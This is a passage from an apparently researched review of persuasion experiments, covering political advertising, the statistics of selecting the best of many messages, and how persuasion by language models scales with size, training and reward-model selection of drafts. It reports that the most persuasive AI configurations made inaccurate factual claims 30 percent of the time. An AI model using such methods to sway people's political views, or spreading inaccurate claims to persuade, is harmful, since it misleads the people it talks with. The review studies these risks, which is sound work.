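Here *bᵢ* is how likely the person thinks consequence *i* is, and *eᵢ* is how good or bad it would be. Better evidence raises *b*, but a message can also persuade without better reasoning by mentioning a more attractive consequence, which has a higher *e*. An experimenter who replaces an unappealing benefit with an appealing one may mistakenly attribute the added persuasion to better reasoning.

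These experiments also provide little evidence about the shape of the response curve. They compare a respectable argument with the one about the author's friend, which is too weak for any campaign to print. That gives only two points on the curve, too few to distinguish one shape from another.

### Stories, statistics and other choices of form

Persuaders also choose the form of their message: whether to tell a story or give statistics, whether to describe what the audience could gain or what it could lose, and whether to mention the opposing case. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed research on 30 such choices. For the typical choice, the correlation between the form people saw and how much it persuaded them was about 0.10. The review covered 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants, according to Utrecht University's *Is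 there a golden formula for designing the most persuasive message?*

A correlation of 0.10 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. If one person sees the better version of a message and another sees the worse one, the first will end up more persuaded about 56 percent of the time. That advantage is weak, but not obviously small for politics. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the difference is five points, which is more than the effect of a typical political advertisement. The comparison is loose because the review covers persuasion in general, not just elections.

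The bigger problem for anyone hoping to use these results is how much they vary. If stories beat statistics by 0.2 standard deviations on average, but the true advantage varied across topics with a standard deviation of 0.3, statistics would be the better choice on a quarter of topics. O'Keefe and Hoeken conclude that persuaders cannot count on the form that is better on average, even when researchers specify the conditions in which it should work.

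### How much political advertisements differ

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they showed a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people either campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. This produced 59 experiments with 34,000 participants. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

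Effects were similar for attack and positive advertisements, for campaigns and outside groups, and for Democratic, Republican and independent viewers. Statistical tests could not reject the hypothesis that every advertisement had exactly the same effect. But Coppock and colleagues also estimated that the standard deviation of effects between experiments was 0.07 on the five-point scale and 2 percentage points for votes, both larger than the average effects. The study is therefore good evidence against hugely persuasive advertisements, but poor evidence that all advertisements are about equally persuasive.

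Theories about persuasive messages can also arise from noise. If journals had published only the statistically significant results on candidate favorability, readers would have seen four experiments, three of them with negative effects. According to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, the one positive effect was 0.43 scale points, almost nine times the average. Theorists could easily have invented an explanation for that advertisement's success.

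A larger set of tests gives a more precise estimate of the variation. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments that 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. More than 500,000 people each watched either one of 617 video advertisements or a public service announcement on a topic such as smoking. The researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns could not withhold unfavorable results.

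Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the researchers rescaled the answers to 0–100. Measured effects vary partly by chance, because different people saw each advertisement. Hewitt and colleagues estimated the average true effect, *μ*, and removed this sampling noise to estimate the standard deviation of the true effects, *τ*.

| Elections | Average effect *μ* (points, 0–100) | Spread *τ* (points) | 95% interval for *τ* | *τ*/*μ* |
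|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.90 to 1.99 | 0.63 |
| 2020, offices below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.00 to 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.50 | 0.40 |

The 2018 average effect is less reliable than the spread of effects across advertisements, because people who saw the placebo were more likely to skip questions or give no opinion. This probably shifted all the estimates in an experiment by the same amount, without changing the differences between them.

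The spread is about half of the average effect, averaged over these results and similar ones for candidate favorability. Hewitt and colleagues therefore stress how much campaigns can gain from finding a better advertisement, while Coppock and colleagues stress how little the advertisements differ. Alexander Coppock is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible. In the 2020 presidential race, an advertisement one standard deviation better than average moved people by an extra 0.34 points on a 100-point scale. That would barely affect any one viewer, but it would give the campaign 40 percent more persuasion from the same airtime. If an average advertisement costs $200 per vote gained, the better one costs $143. Coppock says in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that even the small effects in his experiments could decide a close election.

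Why some advertisements persuaded more than others is much less clear. Research assistants rated each one on features such as tone, messenger, emotional appeal, use of facts and how expensive it looked. Hewitt and colleagues made 39 checks of whether a feature predicted persuasion consistently in different kinds of election, and only one found that it did. In 2020, "pushier" advertisements improved opinions of candidates in both presidential and other races, but they did not consistently win more votes, and the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy. All the main features together explained at most about a third of the variation in effects, and in some elections almost none.

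### Arguments about policy

Advertisements for the same candidate tend to make similar points, so they may understate how much arguments can differ. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) deliberately varied the arguments on 12 British policy issues that divided people but were not the biggest stories of the day, such as a sugar tax, fracking and women's quotas on company boards. They prepared 14 arguments for each side of each issue, 336 in total, with each of the 14 using a different kind of rhetoric. Most came from speeches in Parliament, and the researchers wrote the rest, which were about as convincing as the politicians' arguments.

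In the first experiment, 3,317 people read pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive. Blumenau and Lauderdale then gave each argument a strength, *α*, such that the log-odds of argument *j* beating argument *k* depend on *αⱼ* − *αₖ*. A one-unit advantage in strength multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7. As in chess ratings, beating a strong opponent raises an argument's strength more than beating a weak one.

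Appeals to expert authority did best on average, while personal attacks and metaphors did worst. But strength varied much more within each type of argument than between types. For example, comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments for nationalizing the railways and among the weakest for expanding surveillance powers. The researchers also measured seven features of the texts, including readability and emotional language. Only length was clearly related to strength, with longer arguments doing somewhat better.

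People may be wrong about what persuades them, so eight months later the researchers tested whether these ratings predicted changes in opinion. They showed 6,600 new participants a paragraph for and a paragraph against a policy. Some saw the strongest arguments in favor with the weakest against, and others saw the reverse. Support for the sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher in the first group (interval 13 to 24). The gap exceeded 10 points on six of the 12 issues and was generally largest where the ratings had predicted the biggest difference.

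This partly avoids the circularity of the laboratory studies, because one group's judgments predicted how a different group's opinions would respond. However, a "strong" argument is still one that people find convincing. The 19 points also combine two changes, a better case for the tax and a worse case against it. If the two contributed equally, improving one side's arguments was worth nine or ten points, and this was the issue with the largest effect of the 12. Even so, that is several times the average effect of an advertisement in the American studies. Opinion can evidently respond strongly to argument quality when people haven't already settled on an answer.

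### Whether professionals can pick the winner

Campaigns pay consultants to judge what will persuade voters. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict them. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople greatly overestimated the effects, but once the researchers corrected for this, practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than theirs. The most experienced practitioners and self-described experts on the issue also predicted poorly.

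The experiment had about 390 observations per message, so the measured effects were noisy, and even a perfect forecaster would sometimes have appeared wrong. But the noise affected practitioners and laypeople alike, so it doesn't obviously explain why decades of experience brought so little advantage.

Expertise did help in a smaller study. *Politicizing mask-wearing* reports that academics and behavioral science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages encouraging people to wear masks more accurately than laypeople did, although every group overestimated the effects. With only seven messages, a good guess about one or two can make forecasters look skilled, so the study of 172 messages deserves more weight.

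If professionals cannot tell which messages are persuasive before testing them, a campaign that keeps its consultants' favorite slogans is choosing almost at random among the ideas that seemed good enough to produce. Decades of campaigning may then have done little to improve messages.

### The best of many messages

Campaigns can instead produce many messages, test them and use the winner. If the true effects follow a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *τ*, and the test is perfect, the expected effect of the best of *n* messages is

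*E*(best of *n*) = *μ* + *τ*·*c*(*n*)

where *c*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.54 for 10 messages, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The same formula describes an AI system that drafts many replies and sends the one that scoring software rates highest.

Suppose *μ* is 2 points and *τ* is 1 point. The best of 10 messages should have an effect of 3.54 points, 77 percent more than a message chosen at random. Testing 100 messages instead of 10 adds another 0.97 points, and testing 1,000 adds 0.73 more. The gains shrink but never reach zero, because a bell curve has no upper limit.

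Real tests also have sampling error. If *s* is the standard deviation of that error, the winner's expected true effect and expected measured effect are

true effect = *μ* + *c*(*n*)·*τ*²/√(*τ*² + *s*²)

measured effect = *μ* + *c*(*n*)·√(*τ*² + *s*²)

Noise sometimes makes the test pick a weaker message over a better one, which lowers the average true effect of the chosen message. The winner's measured effect is also usually too high, because random error that raises a message's score makes it more likely to win. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. The table uses an *s* of 1 point, which takes about 900 people per message if individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points.

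| Messages tested | Winner's effect, perfect test (points) | Winner's true effect, noisy test (points) | Winner's measured effect, noisy test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.54 | 3.09 | 4.18 |
| 100 | 4.51 | 3.77 | 5.55 |
| 1,000 | 5.24 | 4.29 | 6.58 |

A test of 1,000 messages would need 900,000 participants and would overstate the winner's effect by more than half. At the prices Hewitt and colleagues use ($15,000 to make an advertisement and $2.50 per participant), going from 100 messages to 1,000 would cost more than $15 million and add about half a point.

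If the number of participants is fixed, testing more messages can make the chosen message weaker. With 9,000 participants, the top-scoring of 10 messages has an expected true effect of 3.09 points, and the top-scoring of 15 does very slightly better. Spreading the same people over 100 messages reduces the winner's expected effect to 2.76 points, and over 1,000 messages, with nine people each, to 2.32. A plot of this effect against the number of messages would show an inverted U, even though the audience had not changed. A campaign can do better by dropping the weakest messages early and using the remaining participants to compare the rest.

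The curse is severe for presidential advertisements, whose true effects differ so little. The 2020 tests had an average of 717 people per advertisement. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points after adjustment for party and other characteristics, the winner of a ten-way test would appear to move people by 2.4 points. Its true effect would be about 1.0, compared with 0.85 for an average advertisement. The best guess for a winner's true effect is therefore not the measured effect but

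*μ* + (measured effect − *μ*)·*τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²)

which pulls the estimate back towards the average, and more strongly when the test is noisy.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had people rate 56 short messages encouraging precautions, then tested the four best in experiments (*Short messages encouraging compliance with COVID-19 public health guidelines*). A message about reciprocity looked effective in one experiment but failed when they repeated the test about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* suggests that the first result may have been a false positive, or that Americans had by then made up their minds about the pandemic. All four messages increased people's intention to take precautions compared with no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health reminder.

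Testing can still be worth a lot to a large campaign. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns that chose how many ads to make and how many people to test them on. At $200 per vote, a $5 million budget would gain 25,000 votes without testing, and the best testing plan would add about 15,000 (61 percent). A $1 million budget would gain 5,000 votes without testing, and the best plan would add about 1,600 (32 percent). Both campaigns would spend more than a tenth of their money on tests. Richer campaigns benefit more because they can afford larger tests and show the winning ad to more people.

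The simulation assumes that advertisements lose the same proportion of their effect between a survey and a real election. If viewers quickly forget the advertisement that did best in the survey, the gain from choosing it could vanish. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption for advertising, though some indirect evidence supports it. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies of 22 message variations, finds that messages' relative effectiveness is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behavior. But the message that is most persuasive once people read it may fail to get their attention outside a survey. In *Not Getting the Message on Climate?*, Carnes and Henderson (2025) found that messages developed in survey experiments were hard to turn into an effective real-world campaign, and they identified attention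 as a key barrier.

### Messages outside the tested range

The variation in advertisements' effects is some evidence that they are not close to a shared ceiling. On the saturating curve, a small percentage increase in quality raises the effect by that percentage multiplied by 1 − *E*/*Emax*, where *E* is the effect and *Emax* is the ceiling. A 10 percent increase in quality raises the effect by about 5 percent for an advertisement at half of the ceiling, but by only 1 percent for one at nine tenths. Advertisements near the same ceiling would therefore have nearly equal effects unless their quality differed enormously. In the Swayable tests, the spread in effects was 40 to 63 percent of the average. However, different messages may have different ceilings. In Bartels's model, the limit depends on the position a message points to, so one advertisement could have a larger effect than another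 because its topic offers more room for persuasion.

The same tests cannot show how high a ceiling might be, because researchers measured the advertisements' effects but had no independent measure of their quality. If the advertisements were all of similar quality, their effects would be similar even if better advertisements were much more persuasive. Their quality probably was fairly similar, since professionals made them for the same party, in the same format, using much the same facts about the candidates. Campaigns had also discarded their worst ideas before production, and no one knows how to produce the best advertisements reliably.

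The best-of-*n* formula cannot fill the gap either, because it is reliable only if a bell curve also describes messages far better than any researchers have tested. The British and American experiments cover hundreds of messages, enough to estimate the middle of the distribution but not its extreme end. A distribution that stops at 6 points and one that continues to 20 could look the same in a sample of that size.

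By this formula, selection alone would achieve little if new messages came from the same distribution as the old ones. With an average of 2 points and a spread of 1, finding a single advertisement with an effect of 13 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues measured for conversations with AI, would take more than 10²⁷ attempts. Those conversations also concerned different topics and held people's attention for longer, so they differ from advertisements in more than quality.

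Changing the distribution of message effects increases persuasion far more than testing more messages from the same distribution. Raising the average effect by one point raises the expected effect of the best message by one point, however many messages are tested. Doubling the spread from 1 point to 2 improves the expected best of 10 messages as much as testing more than 500 messages from the old distribution would. A persuader who can answer a listener's objections, or give relevant evidence that an advertisement has no room for, might raise the average or widen the spread. Experiments comparing fixed messages cannot measure how much that would add.

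## How persuasion grows with model size and training

Researchers can change a language model's size or training while keeping the topic, instructions and audience the same, which they cannot do with a human writer. Models therefore allow the cleanest test so far of whether persuasion keeps increasing as the persuader becomes more capable. The first large test, in 2024, suggested that the persuasive effect of short written messages was near a ceiling. Later experiments with conversations found larger effects and no sign of a limit, and changes in training affected persuasion more than model size did.

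### The ceiling predicted in 2024

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models in the spring of 2024. Twenty-two were open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (the numerical settings a model learns from its training text). The researchers trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions, so that differences in persuasion would come from the underlying models. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the strongest commercial models. Their developers had not disclosed their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

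Every model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as border restrictions and assisted suicide. Each of the 25,982 participants read one message, written by a model or a human, or no message, and then rated their agreement on a 0–100 scale. A model of average size (38 billion parameters) moved readers by 5.8 points. Each doubling of size added about 0.9 points, so a tenfold increase added about 2.9. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones.

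That is a logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling. Yet the first version of the paper, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), reported both a logarithmic law and an "imminent ceiling" on the gains from larger models. The published version presents the ceiling only as a possibility.

Part of the case for a ceiling comes from fitting other curves to the same data. An S-shaped curve that levels off fitted best. It predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters, a hundred times the assumed size of the commercial models, would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than they were, while the logarithmic curve predicts a gain of 5.8 points. But the two curves fit almost equally well. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the rest, the average error was 1.40 for the S-curve and 1.47 for the logarithmic one.

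The case also rests on why larger models did better. The researchers scored each message from 0 to 3, with a point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Models that averaged 2 or less were not persuasive. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. The commercial models already had perfect scores, so larger models could not score higher.

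But a message only has to be competent to get a perfect score, so the score cannot distinguish an adequate argument from a brilliant one. The analysis suggests that much of the gain from size came from models becoming able to write a usable message. It provides little evidence about what happens when a model that already writes competently improves. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that they did not randomly assign these scores, so something else that comes with size could be responsible. They put the ceiling at about 12 points and note that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

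In the same data, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points after accounting for the issue and the model. By the best-of-*n* formula, a persuader who could perfectly identify the best of ten such messages would gain 5.3 points, as much as from making the model about 65 times larger.

### From messages to conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025) tested conversations instead. Its three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position, using one of eight randomly chosen sets of instructions. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but the average conversation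 lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

Some participants read a 200-word message from the same model instead of having a conversation with it. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved them by 2.9 points more than the message did. GPT-4.5's message moved people by 6.9 points, and its conversations by 3.6 points more. The published gains from conversation over the message are 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5, although 2.9 is closer to 48 percent of 6.1.

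A conversation is interactive, but it also lasts longer and contains more material than a 200-word message, which most people read in about a minute. As with the long and short canvassing scripts on immigration, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the extra time and content. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though their study was smaller and could more easily have missed a gain of three points.

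Neither of the written messages in the British experiments came near 12 points, so the 2024 prediction about written messages could still be right.

### Returns to size in conversation

For conversations, the researchers measured a model's size by compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its initial training. Compute increases with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Across all models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open-weight models, which again all had the same further training, the same increase added 1.83 points.

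The conversation study and the 2024 study found similar relationships between model size and persuasion, although the first emphasizes a reliable gain from scale and the second emphasizes diminishing returns. From the smallest to the largest open-weight model in the conversation study, parameters increased 810-fold and compute about 5,000-fold, because the larger model also had more training text. Per tenfold increase in parameters, persuasion therefore rose by about 2.3 points in conversations, compared with 2.9 for written messages.

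Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the gains shrank faster than a logarithmic curve would predict. A more flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better, even though the largest model had about 64,000 times the compute of the smallest. Still, a model with 100 times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would add only an estimated 3.2 points to the 10.6 that those models achieved.

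The pattern did not hold among models that commercial developers had trained in their own ways, where a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The most persuasive model was the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which beat both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 despite having much less estimated compute. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points, although the two were thought to be the same size and to differ only in their later training. On the overall curve, that gain would take about 160 times as much compute. Outside researchers cannot see what OpenAI changed, so the result shows that training can matter this much, but not which kind of training does.

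### Training models to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods of their own. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.26 points, indistinguishable from zero. A likely reason is that a participant's change of opinion is a noisy measure of how good a conversation was. Many of the "most persuasive" conversations were probably ordinary ones with people who happened to be easy to persuade, so imitating them would teach the model little.

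The second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would change.
2. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment.
3. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

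Developers often use such scores to retrain a model so that it produces high-scoring replies in the first place, but this study did not retrain the persuading model this way.

For open-weight models, selecting among draft replies added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. Hackenburg and colleagues report that it raised the effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9. This made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used an estimated 51 times the compute. A persuader without access to a leading model can therefore close much of the gap by generating more drafts and selecting among them.

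For commercial models, the gain was only 0.63 points on an average of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Imperfect scoring makes this problem worse. If the true effects of the drafts and the errors in scoring them both have a standard deviation of 1 point, choosing the top-scoring of 12 drafts adds about 1.15 points. If the true effects vary half as much but the errors stay the same, the gain falls to 0.36 points. Going from 12 drafts to 20 increases the gain by only 15 percent.

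A persuasion ceiling could also explain why the better models gained less, but it would have to be implausibly low. If the ceiling were about 10.6 points, the same proportional improvement on the saturating curve would add 2.3 points to a model starting at 7.3 but only 0.63 to one starting at 9.8. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had already reached 11.8 points, which is above that ceiling.

### The most persuasive combination

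To estimate the effect of combining the best model, instructions, training and personalization, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination would be. The actual effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions averaged 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Among participants who initially disagreed with the position, the averages were 26.1 and 15.2 points, respectively.

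The statistical model made each prediction without using the result of that conversation, which protects the estimate from the winner's curse. But the sample is only 500 conversations, so if opinions vary by about 20 points after adjusting for people's starting views, the margin of error is almost two points. In the most persuasive combinations, 30 percent of factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

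Models reached 15.9 points in early 2025, but a persuader who optimized every part of this system together could probably exceed that. The 500 conversations came from conditions that the researchers had already included for other reasons, and their reward model could select only among replies written under the same instructions.

### Later commercial models

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. The chatbots discussed either a $15 minimum wage or state-resident tuition rates for undocumented immigrants. The outcome was the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

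On tuition, the August chatbots shifted the share of people who agreed with them by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in a similar setting, found no significant difference between a chatbot and human-made video advertisements. Argument quality alone does not explain the newer chatbots' advantage, since a typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, several times as many as anyone can say in a minute. But the earlier experiment also compared conversations with videos, so the difference in format alone cannot explain why the newer chatbots outperformed the video when the earlier one did not.

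Claude models ranked first in both experiments, and Grok 4 ranked last or nearly last. Being good at other tasks evidently does not guarantee persuasiveness, since Grok 4 had recently doubled the score of OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge.

Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade. The other half used the information prompt that had worked best in the British experiments, an instruction to rely on facts and evidence. This table gives each effect as a share of people, in percentage points.

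| Models (August, November) | August, plain | August, information | November, plain | November, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 17.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The information prompt gave no overall advantage. It made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, and the drop was even larger for GPT-5. Most of the other differences could be chance. An instruction that improves one model can harm another, so a persuader who tested it on only one model could easily be wrong about the rest.

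Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in 4,790 conversations. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, unusually often, and conversations with more of these appeals showed larger changes of opinion. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes. They warn that the appeals may not have caused the changes. The association could also arise because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already been persuaded.

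Grok 4 was tested in both experiments, so it can serve as a rough baseline for comparing model generations. On the minimum wage, the other companies' models beat it by an average of 1.2 percentage points in August, and their successors beat it by 4.2 in November. That increase of about 3 points would be a substantial improvement in a few months, but its margin of error is about four points. The experiments also differed in design, since the August chatbots argued only against raising the minimum wage, while the November ones argued against whatever view the participant held.

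### Models and human persuaders

Earlier experiments, taken together, show no clear difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, all available by May 2025. The models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans (interval −0.05 to 0.09), or half a point on a 0–100 scale if the standard deviation is 25.

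This average combines very different experiments, from short vaccination messages by GPT-3 to political conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About three quarters of the variation between the results can't be attributed to chance. Hölbling and colleagues could account for most of it with differences in model, topic and format, but they fitted five such differences to only 12 results. After adjusting for the other differences, their analysis also estimated that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe and suggests that the statistical model was fitting noise.

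A tie with humans probably means that models trained on human writing were, for a time, about as good at persuasion as the people they competed with. If both had reached the limit of what persuasion can do, better models should not have pulled ahead, as the newer chatbots apparently did in the tuition experiment.

### Separating size from training

The evidence that larger models are more persuasive is strongest among open-weight models, because they all had the same further training. The largest of these, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about as much compute as GPT-4o. The British experiments included only two models above that level, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and their developers trained them differently. The effects of size and training are therefore hardest to separate among the largest models, where a ceiling would be most likely to appear.

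The next table shows the persuasive effects predicted from model size alone, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as a baseline and adding 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Effects are in points on the 0–100 attitude scale.

| Model | Estimated compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Effect predicted from size | Measured effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 0 |
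| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 8.6 | 11.8 | +3.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 10.5 | +0.7 |
| Grok 3 | 12 | 10.3 | 9.1 | −1.3 |

Size should add at most 1.7 points across these models, while the differences that size does not explain span more than four points. With so few models, those differences could completely hide a gain from size. The lack of a slope among commercial models is therefore weak evidence that size has stopped helping, and the slope's interval includes the 1.59 points found overall. However, the slope was lower than among open-weight models, and the difference was narrowly significant. Differences in training could explain this, but so could a real flattening among the largest models.

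The 2024 study has the same weakness. Its logarithmic slope predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters will be 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion, yet neither of the two commercial models was significantly more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. This shortfall fits a curve with a ceiling better than a logarithmic one. But the commercial models were also the only ones with their developers' own training. Hackenburg and colleagues thought it unlikely that this training had made them less persuasive. However, the 3.5-point gap later found between two versions of GPT-4o shows that training can produce most of such a shortfall, even if no one intends it.

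This problem does not affect the finding of diminishing returns to size, which appear among models with identical further training. Nor does it affect the finding that training can make a model of a fixed size more persuasive, because the researchers randomly assigned whether a reward model chose the replies. But it prevents any firm claim about whether increasing size beyond the level of GPT-4o adds to persuasion. Even if the gains from size stopped there, training could still increase persuasion, since retraining raised GPT-4o's effect without making the model larger.

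Nobody has yet measured how persuasiveness changes with the amount of training. The experiments compare models with and without a particular training method, or two versions that differ in unknown ways, so they can't show whether a second round of training would add as much as the first. To find out, researchers would have to give one model increasing amounts of persuasion training and test each stage on similar people.

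## The amount of information and the AI advantage over expert persuaders

In text conversations, recent language models persuade people more than expert humans do, and they write several times as much. To test whether the extra material explains the advantage, researchers have slowed models down, coached people to say more, and told models to argue without facts. Facts matter a great deal, but each additional one probably adds less than the last.

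### AI against debaters and canvassers

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 participants talked with AI models or with one of 295 human persuaders. The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policies, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders came from five groups:

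- random laypeople from the online platform that also supplied the participants
- selected laypeople, who had won a four-round online persuasion tournament
- elite debaters from world championship debating
- elite debaters who had since received coaching
- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations each

The experts had time to prepare and financial incentives to do well. They could choose their issues, research them in advance and win cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week ahead and competed for the same prizes as the selected laypeople. Before the first experiment, each debater practiced with real participants for about an hour and a half but did not learn how persuasive those conversations had been.

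In the first two experiments, AI moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points on the 0–100 scale, and the debaters moved them by 6.0 points less, or about 8 points. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points (interval 5.4 to 8.5), and AI moved them by 5.9 points more. All human persuaders together averaged 7.3 points among participants who later answered a follow-up survey, so the laypeople cannot have been very far behind the experts.

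Individuals within each group were also similarly persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that persuaders' true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points within a group, and no individual did better than AI. By the best-of-*n* formula, the best of 1,000 debaters would be only 2.3 points more persuasive than the average one. If skill at arguing made a large difference in these conversations, world-class debaters should have stood out more.

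The chat software may have held the human persuaders back, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues had to block pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a campaign worker who could paste from a file of good answers would be faster. The canvassers' experience also came from talking to people, so typed chat was unfamiliar to them. These constraints don't explain away the six-point gap, but they limit the result to typed conversations between strangers.

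The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children, a cause the canvassers knew well. Eighteen of them came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking with Claude, and those who donated gave larger amounts. The estimate that Claude's effect was three times as large is imprecise because the control group had only 341 people, but the gap of 14.7 pence between Claude and the canvassers is clear (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

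The donation result is weaker evidence about the amount of information than the attitude results are. Claude's only strategy was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, yet participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including emotional ones. The ratings may therefore reflect a general sense of having been convinced. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The donation also required little sacrifice, because participants were giving away part of an unexpected pound.

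### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

After the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave debaters a coaching tool. It let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what AI would have said at key moments. The coached debaters made 54 percent more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from zero. The gap between them and AI narrowed more, from 6.0 points to 4.1, presumably because AI did slightly worse in the second experiment than in the first.

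The researchers also tried the reverse, limiting the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, with targets of 51 words per message and 92 seconds between messages. Delaying a reply is easy, but models don't reliably write to a set length, so the researchers adjusted the length instruction every day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of conversations already collected, they told the model to write (*E* − *p*·*M*)/(1 − *p*) words per message the next day. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its new target would be 42.

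| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Effect relative to unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

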